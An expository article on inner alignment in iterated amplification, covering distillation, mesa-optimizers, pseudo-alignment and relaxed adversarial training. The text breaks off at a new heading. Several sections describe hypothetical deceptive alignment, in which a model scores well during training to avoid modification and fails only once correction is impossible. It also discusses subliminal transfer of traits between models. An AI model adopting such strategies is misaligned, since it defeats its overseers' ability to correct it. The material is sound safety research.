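# Inner alignment of the distilled model in iterated amplification, and the 2019 proposals for relaxed adversarial training

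## Iterated amplification and its distillation step

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks too hard for any person to demonstrate or grade. It alternates two operations. In *amplification*, a person answers a hard question by splitting it among many copies of an existing model and combining their answers. In *distillation*, a new model is trained to give the same answers directly, using a small fraction of the resources. Copies of the new model then help the person answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The person and the copies, together called the overseer, teach and supervise each new model.

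Distillation makes a model's answers resemble the overseer's. The model's *inner alignment* concerns whether it is aiming at that resemblance or at something else that happened to produce it during training.

Paul Christiano developed the method. After completing a PhD in learning theory in 2017, he joined OpenAI to do alignment research and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) published the first experiments, on toy problems, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that October. Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary when they announced it for OpenAI. Some of the sharpest criticism came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, its co-founder Yudkowsky (2018) complained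 that he could find no concrete version of the scheme in which all the parts worked at once. Evan Hubinger worked on the inner alignment side of the problem at OpenAI in 2019, under Christiano's guidance. By May 2020 he was at MIRI, where he compared iterated amplification with rival proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020).

### How the two operations work

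Machine learning needs a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. A program can compute this signal for the game of Go, and people can supply it for labelling photographs. It is harder to get when the question is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, because human judgement may be far off and the real evidence arrives ten years later. The usual workaround is to train on a measurable proxy, such as user satisfaction, but Christiano and colleagues warn that a system strongly optimised for high ratings may end up manipulating the people who give them.

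Amplification is an attempt to build the missing signal from easier ones. Someone who cannot compare the two designs outright can still ask one copy of the model to estimate costs, another to identify the neighbourhoods each design serves badly, and a third to look for risks, and then weigh their answers. Each of those questions can be split further. The splitting does not have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10 per cent better than one copy alone, the single copy can already learn from their joint answer.

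Write M for the model and, following Hubinger, Amp(M) for a person answering questions with access to M. One round of the method is then

M<sub>n+1</sub> = Distill(Amp(M<sub>n</sub>)).

Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network to guide a slow search through possible moves. The search picks better moves than the network could alone, and the network then learns to predict the search's picks. Iterated amplification has no outside standard like the rules that determine who wins at Go, and its goal exists only in how the person divides questions and combines the answers.

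Suppose 64 lockers each hold a slip with a locker number on it, and no two slips are alike. Each question gives a starting locker and a number of steps, such as "If you start at locker 5 and follow the slips four times, where do you end up?" (This is an everyday version of a task that Christiano and colleagues used.) The person can open only one locker at a time. The model receives the contents of all 64 along with the question, and because the slips differ from one puzzle to the next, it has to learn a skill rather than memorise a list. Assume that a session with the person takes two minutes and a call to the model takes one second (both times are invented).

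In the first round M is untrained and answers at random, so the person ignores it. To answer a two-step question that starts at locker 5, the person opens locker 5, finds the number 17, opens locker 17 and finds 42. This takes two minutes. After training on many such questions and answers, the new model M<sub>1</sub> answers two-step questions in one second.

In the second round the question is four steps from locker 5. The person asks one copy of M<sub>1</sub> for two steps from 5 and gets 42, then asks another copy for two steps from 42 and gets 9. The answer is 9, at a cost of two minutes and two seconds. Training on answers of this kind produces M<sub>2</sub>, which handles four-step questions in one second. A third round reaches eight steps, and so on:

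| Steps | People delegating to people, no model | Amp(M), before distillation | M, after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 min | 2 min | 1 s |
| 4 | 6 min | 2 min 2 s | 1 s |
| 8 | 14 min | 2 min 2 s | 1 s |
| 64 | 126 min | 2 min 2 s | 1 s |

Without any model, a four-step question takes three sessions (one person consulting two others), an eight-step question takes seven, and a 64-step question takes 63. Distillation stops that growth because each round trains a model to do the work of a whole layer of the tree in a single call. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an exponentially large team of people. The table leaves out the work of training, which is done in advance.

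Christiano and colleagues ran five tasks of this sort, using a short hand-written program in place of a person. The models learned all five, at worst somewhat more slowly than models trained on the correct answers, and with about twice the computation per question. The splitting program had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments show that a model can learn through this loop, but they could not test whether people can split up real questions this way, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. The results also have little bearing on safety, because a locker puzzle gives a model no opportunity to cause harm.

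According to the paper, training discards the tree of subquestions and gives the model only questions and final answers, so the model may reach those answers by a method nothing like the person's.

### The inductive argument

The case for the safety of the scheme has the form of a proof by induction:

1. The first overseer is a person, and the person is trustworthy.
2. If a model M<sub>n</sub> is trustworthy, then so is Amp(M<sub>n</sub>), the person working with copies of it.
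3. If Amp(M<sub>n</sub>) is trustworthy, then so is M<sub>n+1</sub>, the model distilled from it.
4. Therefore every model in the series is trustworthy, however capable it becomes.

Cotra says the claims about amplification and distillation seem necessary for the scheme to work but are probably not sufficient. In her summary, the first model starts near human level, but the argument doesn't require this. If the first model is useless, the amplified system is just the person, and the first distillation copies whatever the person can do unaided.

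The claim about amplification is open to doubt, because a team of well-meaning assistants can still behave badly as a whole. Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the example of a team asked to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants chooses raising the number of views as a subgoal. Another group, competent and obedient but unaware of the purpose, raises the number by counting every view three times.

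The risk of failure also accumulates over rounds. If each round had a 99 per cent chance of preserving trustworthiness, independently of the others, trustworthiness would survive 100 rounds only about 37 per cent of the time. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) responds by having the induction preserve a different property. He calls an agent *corrigible* if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in control of it. An agent with a slightly wrong picture of human values may pass the error on to its successor, where it can grow. A corrigible agent with the same wrong picture would still act on the fact that its overseer wants the picture improved, so small errors should tend to shrink. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

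Yudkowsky was not persuaded. According to Christiano, he worried that a system could look corrigible while it was less capable than people, then develop extreme behaviour when a more powerful intelligence worked through the same principle. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape the reasoning itself, leaving no separate principle to reinterpret. But he conceded that if a model has to learn corrigible reasoning, as it does in distillation, that learning can fail like any other. Corrigibility does not protect against this failure, because it helps only a system that is already corrigible.

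### What the distillation claim takes for granted

A neural network is a long formula with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. *Gradient descent* is the usual way to set them. A program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error with a formula known as the loss, works out for each parameter which small change would lower the loss, makes all those changes, and repeats. For distillation by imitation the loss is, roughly,

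L(M) = E<sub>q∼D</sub> [ ℓ( M(q), Amp(M<sub>n</sub>)(q) ) ],

where q is a question, ℓ measures how far the model's answer lies from the overseer's, and the E stands for an average over D. D is the *training distribution*: the questions that come up in training, each with its frequency. The *deployment distribution* is the corresponding spread of questions that the finished model meets in use. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the two.

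The loss depends only on the model's answers to questions from D, not on how the model arrives at them. Two models that give the same answers on every training question therefore have the same loss, which gives no reason to prefer one over the other, even if they behave differently on other inputs.

In the locker example, suppose one model always follows the slips, and a second follows them except when lockers 1 to 6 hold 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, in which case it answers "1" to everything. That pattern occurs in about one in 54 billion random arrangements. Tens of millions of training examples would almost certainly never include it, so both models would have the same loss and gradient descent would have nothing to correct. Nobody expects training to produce this particular exception, but many models have equally low loss. Which one results depends on the kinds of solution the training process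 reaches most easily, and those are poorly understood.

So a low loss shows that the model's answers match the overseer's on the kind of question it was trained on. The induction requires more, because the model must do nothing harmful on any question it may meet. The argument closes this gap by assuming that a model trained to imitate only imitates. The model must have learned something like the rule "give the overseer's answer", which holds everywhere, rather than another rule that happens to agree with it on D. Cotra's condition on distillation includes this assumption explicitly, since it requires a copy of the overseer's behaviour "without introducing any misaligned optimization". That is acceptable as a condition, but it means that the argument presupposes inner alignment and cannot establish it.

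The assumption has some support. If the overseer's answers are harmless, any harmful answer the model gives in training differs from them and raises the loss, so gradient descent discourages such answers. An ordinary mistake on an unfamiliar question may also be tolerable. Researchers were more worried that the trained model might itself search for ways to reach some goal (*learned optimization*) and match the overseer in training because that serves the goal.

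Hubinger distinguishes *outer alignment*, whether we would like a model that was trying to do what the loss rewards, from *inner alignment*, whether the model that training produces is trying to do that. In the case of imitation, a perfect imitator would satisfy M = Amp(M). The solution is a vast tree of people consulting people, which Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", so outer alignment depends on whether we would trust such a tree. The YouTube team is an outer alignment problem because even a perfect imitation of it would triple-count the views. The second locker model is an inner alignment problem. Training would reach HCH only in the limit of an unlimited model and unlimited data covering every possible input, where every pattern of slips would be tested, and no actual training run reaches that limit.

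Distillation can also use reward instead of imitation. The model proposes an answer, the overseer Amp(M) scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would need rewards. Imitation trains the model to give the answers the overseer would have given, while reward lets it find better answers, but also answers that score well because they mislead the overseer. The inner alignment question remains in a new form under reward, since a model can score highly throughout training while pursuing something other than high scores.

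Zhu says that imitation in Christiano's plan mostly gets each new model started, while most of the assurance comes from reward, robustness training, and having the overseer check the model's reasoning. He calls it a common misconception that the plan consists of repeated imitation. With this fair correction, Zhu in effect agrees that imitation alone cannot support the claim about distillation.

Repeating amplification and distillation makes the gap more serious than it would be for a single model trained once. The method inherently causes distribution shift, because the person asks harder and different subquestions as the model improves. Christiano and colleagues require the training questions to cover these too, but leave the designer to arrange that. Each distilled model also becomes part of the next overseer. The person at the top stays the same, but almost everything the person knows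 about a hard question comes from copies of the model. If M<sub>1</sub> departs from imitation on some rare kind of question, Amp(M<sub>1</sub>) can repeat the departure in its answers, and M<sub>2</sub> then learns it as the correct response.

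## How a distilled model could come to pursue goals of its own

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), is the source of the usual vocabulary for learned optimization. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on the system's internal process. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A chess program that compares thousands of continuations before it moves is an optimizer, and so is gradient descent, which searches through parameter settings for a low loss.

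Gradient descent might therefore produce a network that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from the Greek for "below", as a counterpart to *meta*. The term refers to the whole trained network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The *base objective* is the loss or reward that gradient descent optimizes, and the *mesa-objective* is the objective that the network's own search uses. A model's "goal" here means only the score that guides its search, and having one does not imply that the model is aware.

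Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced human brains that pursue food, company and comfort instead. People who decide not to have children don't pass on their genes, yet they may be very successful at achieving their own goals. Hubinger and colleagues call the analogy evocative but say it would not hold up under intense scrutiny.

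A model is *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that pursues red things will navigate just as skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

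The same group also published the paper as a series of forum posts. One of them, *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), sorts pseudo-aligned models by the reason they do well in training, using cleaning robots as examples.

In *proxy alignment*, the model pursues something that correlates with the base objective during training. For example, a robot trained to clean floors might try to maximize the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot might try to maximize the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors to collect their dust, but it would vacuum the soil out of a potted plant if that were easier to get.

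In *approximate alignment*, the model pursues the base objective as well as its parameters can represent it, and the representation is a little off.

In *suboptimality alignment*, the model has the wrong objective, but a mistake leads it to behave well anyway. For example, a robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence will clean diligently as long as it believes that dirt vanishes when swept up. It will stop being useful once it learns that the dirt still exists.

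In distillation, the base objective is to give the answer that Amp(M<sub>n</sub>) would give. In a hypothetical case of proxy alignment, the model instead looks for answers its reader will accept without further questions. The overseer's answers mostly have that property, so the model would match them closely. But if the reader would also accept a confident falsehood, the model might give that instead. Suboptimality alignment would be a particular problem for iterated amplification, because the method is supposed to make models more capable with each round, and greater capability tends to remove the mistakes that make such a model appear aligned.

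Iterated amplification gets only a footnote in the 2019 paper. Applied to distillation, though, the paper's ideas give an argument in five steps:

1. Imitating an overseer that reasons well favours models that search.
2. Training selects for good answers on the training questions, whatever objective lies behind them.
3. Many objectives lead to the same answers on those questions.
4. A model that understands its training may give good answers in order to avoid modification.
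5. A model with the wrong objective then becomes part of the next overseer.

### Does imitation produce search?

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might favour search. Suppose a task comes in N kinds, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of "optimization power" to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Producing a model that does x bits of searching for itself every time it runs costs f(x) of those bits. The remainder goes into ready-made rules of thumb, spread across the N kinds. Each kind of task then gets

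(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. Say that each bit of search costs 20 bits of training (an invented figure). With 10 kinds of task, the same 20 bits would have bought 2 bits of rules of thumb for every kind, so search is a bad deal. With 1,000 kinds they would have bought only 0.02 bits for each, and search wins easily. An overseer who will take any question a person can split up is about as varied a task as anyone could set.

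The toy model assumes that f(x) stays the same however varied the task is. One commenter on the online version thought this plainly false, because a good searcher relies on knowledge of its domain. Hubinger and colleagues now claim only that f(x) is relatively independent of the environment. Another commenter pointed out that search generalises well only if the model can work out, in a new situation, what its options are, what each would lead to, and how good the result would be.

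A second argument applies more directly to distillation than to most uses of machine learning, because imitating Amp(M) largely means predicting a person's answers. To predict what a person will decide, a model may end up running something like that person's judgement, including their motives. A model that acted on a faithful copy of a trustworthy person's motives would be close to what Christiano wants, but an unfaithful copy would be a problem.

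The need for speed, by contrast, favours rules of thumb over search, because a distilled model has to answer in one quick call what took the overseer a long consultation. But *The Inner Alignment Problem* argues that a time penalty can also favour proxy objectives in models that search anyway. A proxy that is quick to evaluate leaves such a model more time for planning than an objective that requires it to work out what the overseer would say.

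The 2019 paper is mostly about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A reader commented under the online version that the paper had left out supervised learning, in which a system learns from correct answers, and that a predictor trained on varied enough data could also become a mesa-optimizer. This omission was serious for iterated amplification, because distillation by imitation is supervised learning.

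Commenters also disagreed about whether search is ever necessary. One argued that, on realistic tasks, a large enough set of rules of thumb could reach any level of performance. Another replied with a game in which players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string, and a scrambling function replaces the string after every turn. Rules of thumb seem useless there, and a player has to try out the continuations. The example works, but the game has little practical use. Chess is a better test, and Hubinger and colleagues had already predicted that a plain network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play it well.

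In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) distilled the chess engine Stockfish 16 into neural networks. They ran the engine on every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, and trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to reproduce the estimates. The largest network judges one move at a time with no explicit search, and a simple program plays the move with the best estimate. On Lichess it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish it had learned from. Nearly every new game reaches positions absent from the training data, so memorisation can't account for the result.

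Nobody can tell from playing strength alone whether the network looks ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) therefore examined the internals of a similar network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines its network with a search program, but they studied the network alone. Leela's developers had trained this version of the network by supervised learning on the results of searches guided by an earlier version. This training closely resembles the distillation step of iterated amplification, with a search program in place of the overseer.

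Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker one does not. They ran the network on each puzzle, replaced its internal values for one square of the board with values from a slightly altered position, and measured how the answer changed. A large change means that the network was using the information it had stored for that square. Replacing the values for the square where the player would move a piece after the opponent's reply had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For the most influential of the 61 ordinary squares, the equivalent drop was only to about 37 per cent. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the square of that later move from the network's internal values. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when it used the values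 of a network with random parameters.

So a network trained only to copy the results of searches learned to look ahead. However, Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line of play per puzzle, and they reserved the word "search" for comparing several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same network does compare lines. Disturbing the squares that belonged to one promising line often made the network switch to the alternative line. He also found traces of moves up to the seventh in the sequence, counting both players' moves, though the traces were faint by then. These results varied greatly with the type of position.

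This is good evidence that supervised imitation can produce something like internal search. It does not show that the network is a mesa-optimizer as the 2019 paper defines one, because the experiments trace future moves but do not identify an objective that the network scores them against. Looking ahead is also unusually useful in chess, as Jenner and colleagues note, and it may be less useful to a model that answers questions about transit policy.

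### What training leaves open

Because the loss depends only on a model's answers, training selects for answers and not for objectives. *The Inner Alignment Problem* writes this as

θ\* = argmax<sub>θ</sub> E[ O<sub>base</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub>) ], where π<sub>θ</sub> = argmax<sub>π</sub> E[ O<sub>mesa</sub>(π | θ) ].

Here θ stands for the parameters and π<sub>θ</sub> for the behaviour they produce. The model behaves in whatever way scores best on its mesa-objective, while training selects the parameters whose behaviour scores best on the base objective. In distillation, O<sub>base</sub> is the negative of the loss.

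More informative data may not help training distinguish between objectives. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward is for light. A model that pursues button presses and a model that pursues light will both press the button as often as they can. The ten-second delay in the data shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but this doesn't lead training to favor the model that pursues light, because both models score perfectly.

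An imitator could, for example, aim to give the overseer's answer, an answer the person would endorse, or whatever answer keeps the model in service. On ordinary questions, these objectives could lead to the same answer almost every time. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned, because there are many more wrong objectives than right ones.

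Counting alone can't establish that because, as with the two locker models, the outcome depends on how easily training reaches each objective. The paper argues that some wrong objective will usually be simpler than the right one, and that a model doesn't benefit from learning how a proxy relates to the base objective until it has learned to pursue the proxy. Both points are plausible, but they seem weaker for imitation than for evolution. Early humans had no way to find out about DNA, whereas a distilled model sees the overseer's answers throughout training.

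A Leela network has departed from its teacher. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would have chosen at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the winning move and the final output did not. Almost half of these ended in checkmate. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was working normally, but the late layers favoured safe play, and the correct moves were mostly sacrifices and other forcing moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values to reduce its caution about the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

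They then tested the same positions with the search that supplies Leela's training data. On average it put 93.1 per cent of its weight on the winning move, so the teacher would have given the right answer. The student had computed that answer but played something else. Positions like these had most likely never come up in training, where caution is usually sensible.

This counts against the assumption that a model trained to imitate does nothing but imitate. However, a habit of caution is very different from a hidden goal, and Sandmann and colleagues deliberately collected failures. The network solved 88.6 per cent of an ordinary set of puzzles without any adjustment. The result also fits poorly with the theory of mesa-optimizers, in which a model's search determines what the model does, because here something else overrode the look-ahead. One critic of the 2019 paper had suspected that real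 models would be messy in roughly this way, with broad abilities but no single objective that explains their behaviour in new situations. Such models could still be dangerous, but the idea of a single mesa-objective would not describe them well.

Yudkowsky had raised a more general form of the problem in a 2018 discussion of Zhu's FAQ. He complained that Christiano kept reasoning as if training for X produces X. In Yudkowsky's view, it produces something that mostly conforms to X but has "weird squiggles", meaning unintended behavior on inputs that look ordinary compared with the training data. For example, subtly altered photographs can fool image classifiers. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles. A large enough squiggle could amount to a mesa-optimizer (formerly called a "daemon"). An AI pursuing a difficult goal would run into squiggles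 because it keeps generating unusual inputs for itself.

Christiano answered that he wasn't hoping for an exact match. If the inputs change and the model starts making mistakes, its developers can retrain it on the new inputs. Retraining fails only when a mistake destroys the means of correcting it, for instance if the model dismantles the training process. He therefore wanted to rule out only catastrophic failures, meaning those that nobody could recover from even if they happened in the laboratory. Far more models would meet this requirement than would match exactly, because a model could avoid doing anything irreversibly destructive while still getting plenty of things wrong. Leela's missed checkmates, or their equivalent in a question-answering model, would usually be tolerable.

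That reply seems right for most squiggles. It does not cover a model that is competently pursuing something else, because such a model's failures wouldn't be random and could well be catastrophic. Another participant doubted that avoiding catastrophe can be separated from the rest of the job. If an AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, nearly everything it works out affects whether there is a catastrophe, and many small errors in the same direction could add up to one. Christiano's answer also depended on finding a way to train for the safety margin, and in 2018 he described this as a hope.

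### Good behaviour as a strategy

In the cases so far, the model's objective happens to agree with the overseer's on the training questions. In *deceptive alignment*, the model has some other objective, represents the fact that training will change it if it scores badly, and scores well to prevent that.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid of nine squares. The base objective is for the robot to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. There are five runs, and training can change the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first run, training gives it the objective of reaching A, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that knows all this can therefore reach B more often by going to A throughout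 training.

The paper gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective must extend beyond the next change to its parameters. The model must have some idea of what training selects for. It must also expect the threat of modification to end at some point, either because training stops or because of something the model does.

Distillation meets some of these conditions more clearly than others. It is hard to see why answering separate questions would give a model an objective that reaches past the next update, and Hubinger and colleagues admit they don't know when training would encourage one. They think it most likely when a task involves planning across episodes. Iterated amplification does, however, practically teach the model about the training process. In Christiano's 2018 plan, roughly half of the overseer's top-level tasks were to check whether the model currently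 in training was safe. Copies of the model would help with those checks, so the model would learn to reason about how people train and test models like itself. For a model distilled in one round and used in the next, the threat of modification also has an obvious end point, when the model's own training is over.

Even a model that meets all three conditions might end up with the right objective. The paper relies on a distinction that Christiano suggested: during training, a model can *internalize* the base objective and pursue it, or merely *model* it as a fact about the world. A deceptively aligned model does only the latter. Once it behaves well for strategic reasons, its real objective hardly affects its answers, so training has almost nothing left to correct. Hubinger and colleagues say that the objective then "crystallizes".

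In a middle route, the model's objective comes to refer to its knowledge of the base objective, as in "whatever the overseer would want". This resembles Christiano's corrigibility and would suit iterated amplification very well. But the model must understand the base objective well before its own objective can refer to it, and a model with that understanding may already be deceptive if it meets the other conditions for deception.

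The paper gives arguments on both sides about which outcome training favours. A deceptive model has to watch for a chance to pursue its own goals while also answering questions. Distillation rewards speed, so this extra work should count against deception, although it may be negligible on hard questions. On the other hand, a deceptive model can be simpler, since it can work out what the overseer wants when needed instead of storing a full description in its objective. It may also learn what training selects for before gradient descent, which works in many small steps, can change its goals. Hubinger and colleagues call this analysis speculative, and they were certain that the systems of 2019 were not dangerous mesa-optimizers. This step requires the most assumptions of the five, but it would also do the most damage to Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, because a deceptive model would wait to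 fail until nobody could correct the failure.

### From one round to the next

Yudkowsky thought that using each model to help train the next undermined the recursive plan. Gradient descent is neutral because it has no preferences about the model it produces, but an AI that helps train its successor is neutral only if its own training went well.

The person at the top might catch a flaw that spreads through visibly bad answers, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that traits can spread without any, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up. The researchers give a language model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and have it continue sequences of numbers, producing text like "845, 778, 982". They then train a second model, the student, on this output, which never mentions cats. When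 asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically names cats.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also demonstrated it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. Schrodi and colleagues found it in another small model, Gemma-3-4B-it. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outside researchers can't easily determine whether LoRA explains the effect in the GPT models.

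The experiment bears on two steps of the argument, since it shows that training on one kind of output can change behaviour on unrelated questions and that a trait can pass from teacher to student through data a careful reader would approve. It did not test iterated amplification, where the person's own contribution might dilute whatever the copies pass on. The trait was also a fondness for cats planted by an instruction, not an objective that a model acquired by itself and pursues through search. Still, if the effect carries over, an overseer who checks every training answer for signs of a bad objective could find nothing wrong and still pass the objective on.

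Iterated amplification may also help with the problem it creates. The 2019 paper raised the concern that catching a misaligned model might require a training process that is better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them, and that building such a process might require another trained system with the same weakness. In a comment on *The Inner Alignment Problem*, the researcher Wei Dai asked whether iterated amplification wasn't meant to solve this very problem. Hubinger agreed that it was a good candidate. He thought it mainly helped with outer alignment, but that it would also let an adversary looking for the model's failures question the system during training. He added that other training schemes could probably do the same.

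## Asking for acceptable behaviour on every input

Christiano's answer to most of Yudkowsky's squiggles was to retrain the model on whatever new inputs it got wrong. Learning theorists measure how well this can work by *regret*, the total loss a learner runs up over T questions minus the total for the best single model in some class H on the same questions:

Regret(T) = Σ<sub>t≤T</sub> ℓ<sub>t</sub>(M<sub>t</sub>) − min<sub>h∈H</sub> Σ<sub>t≤T</sub> ℓ<sub>t</sub>(h).

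Here M<sub>t</sub> is the model in use at question t, and ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the loss on that question. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, even if the questions keep changing, so the excess loss per question shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the bound is 1,000 extra mistakes in ten million questions (invented figures). That is excellent for routine work, but the bound doesn't limit how much harm each mistake does, and all 1,000 could come in a row just after deployment. Christiano noted that a system trained this way could perform arbitrarily badly once deployed, until its developers fed in corrective data. After a catastrophe, they generally couldn't supply that data.

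Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) call a setting *low-stakes* if no single action can be catastrophic, so good average performance is enough. In a *high-stakes* setting, developers also have to avoid the worst failures. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing alignment into two corresponding problems: judging outputs well enough to train on them, and avoiding catastrophe. Amplification mainly addresses the first.

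Christiano had treated catastrophe as a separate problem since at least *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), where he claimed only that his model of it "avoids being obviously impossible". A reader doubted the need for a separate aim, arguing that even a corrigible agent of low ability would know enough to avoid catastrophes. That may be true, but developers still need some assurance that training has produced a corrigible agent.

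### Acceptability

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) follows Christiano in defining *acceptability* by two conditions:

1. If the model always behaves acceptably, and earns a high reward on average, its developers can be happy with it.
2. Requiring acceptable behaviour on every input does not make a hard problem much harder.

These conditions are in tension. Requiring every answer to be correct would meet condition 1 but make the problem enormously harder. Requiring every answer to be in English would add almost no difficulty, but a model can do a great deal of harm in English. The definition therefore states what a standard must achieve without showing that any standard can achieve it. Hubinger's candidates are corrigibility, non-deception and myopia (caring only about the present output). Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does failing to do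 anything interesting. For example, a model behaves acceptably if it recommends the wrong transit design because it misjudged the traffic, but not if it falsifies the cost estimates to gain control of the budget.

Shah (2020), in *AI Alignment 2018–19 Review*, thought corrigibility looked particularly easy to verify, because keeping people in control seems to mean the same thing whatever field the agent works in. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that corrigibility would be hard to obtain. He imagined a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17), acts on the belief even at a loss, and never reconsiders. He thought such a mind was possible but very unlikely to result from training on examples labelled as though 51 were prime, because so much of what a capable mind learns conflicts with the belief. Deferring to people seemed to him an equally unnatural way for a mind to think.

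Christiano preferred to ask how much bigger a model would have to be to do its task well and also behave corrigibly on every input. This is a more useful question than whether corrigibility is natural, because researchers could in principle measure the answer. For image classifiers that fail on subtly altered photographs, he guessed that the smallest network that gets every altered photograph right is bigger than the smallest that gets most of them right, but that adversarial training would probably succeed with enough capacity and data. Acceptable behaviour on every input should require less extra capacity than that, since it allows ordinary mistakes. Condition 2 depends on a measurement of this capacity, but neither man had one.

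Christiano aimed more narrowly to prevent *malign* failures, in which a model remains competent but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. In a *benign* failure, the model meets a situation it can't handle and performs poorly. It may behave erratically, or an outside attacker may exploit it. Benign failures can still be disastrous when the stakes are high, but they don't systematically work against human values. Christiano thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. He thought malign failures were less likely and might be avoidable altogether.

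The distinction between honest mistakes and malign failures can blur. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction is an honest mistake, but the system then applies its full intelligence to the wrong goal. Christiano hoped that aiming for corrigible behaviour, rather than the best possible outcome, would make the distinction sharper, though he called this hope highly speculative. Even if this works, ruling out malign failures does not ensure competence, and a benign model that misreads a sensor at a chemical plant can still kill people.

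### Why a penalty in the loss falls short

The obvious way to get acceptable behaviour is to penalise unacceptable behaviour in training. Let U(M, q) be 1 if the model's answer to q is unacceptable and 0 otherwise, and add it to the distillation loss with a large weight λ:

L<sub>λ</sub>(M) = E<sub>q∼D</sub> [ ℓ( M(q), Amp(M<sub>n</sub>)(q) ) + λ U(M, q) ].

If this average is at most ε, then the chance of an unacceptable answer to a question drawn from D is at most ε/λ, because ℓ is never negative. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 1,000,000, the bound is one in 100 million. That is low, but it still allows about ten unacceptable answers in a billion questions. The developers also have to estimate the average from a limited sample.

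It also applies only to D. For a deployment distribution D′, the corresponding bound is

P<sub>q∼D′</sub>( U(M, q) = 1 ) ≤ (ε/λ) · max<sub>q</sub> D′(q)/D(q),

and the last factor can be as large as you like. Take the locker model that goes wrong when the first six lockers hold 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and suppose that its answer there counts as unacceptable. The pattern is so rare in random puzzles that even a penalty of a million adds only about 0.00002 to the average loss, and if the training examples miss it, the penalty has no effect at all. If somebody in deployment likes tidy patterns and uses this one in every hundredth puzzle, the model fails 1 per cent of the time.

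Hubinger therefore describes the result as an average-case guarantee that holds only without distribution shift. He expects any safe system to include a penalty of this kind, but says it may not be enough by itself, because a model can still be pseudo-aligned or deceptively aligned even when its loss includes acceptability.

### Searching for failures

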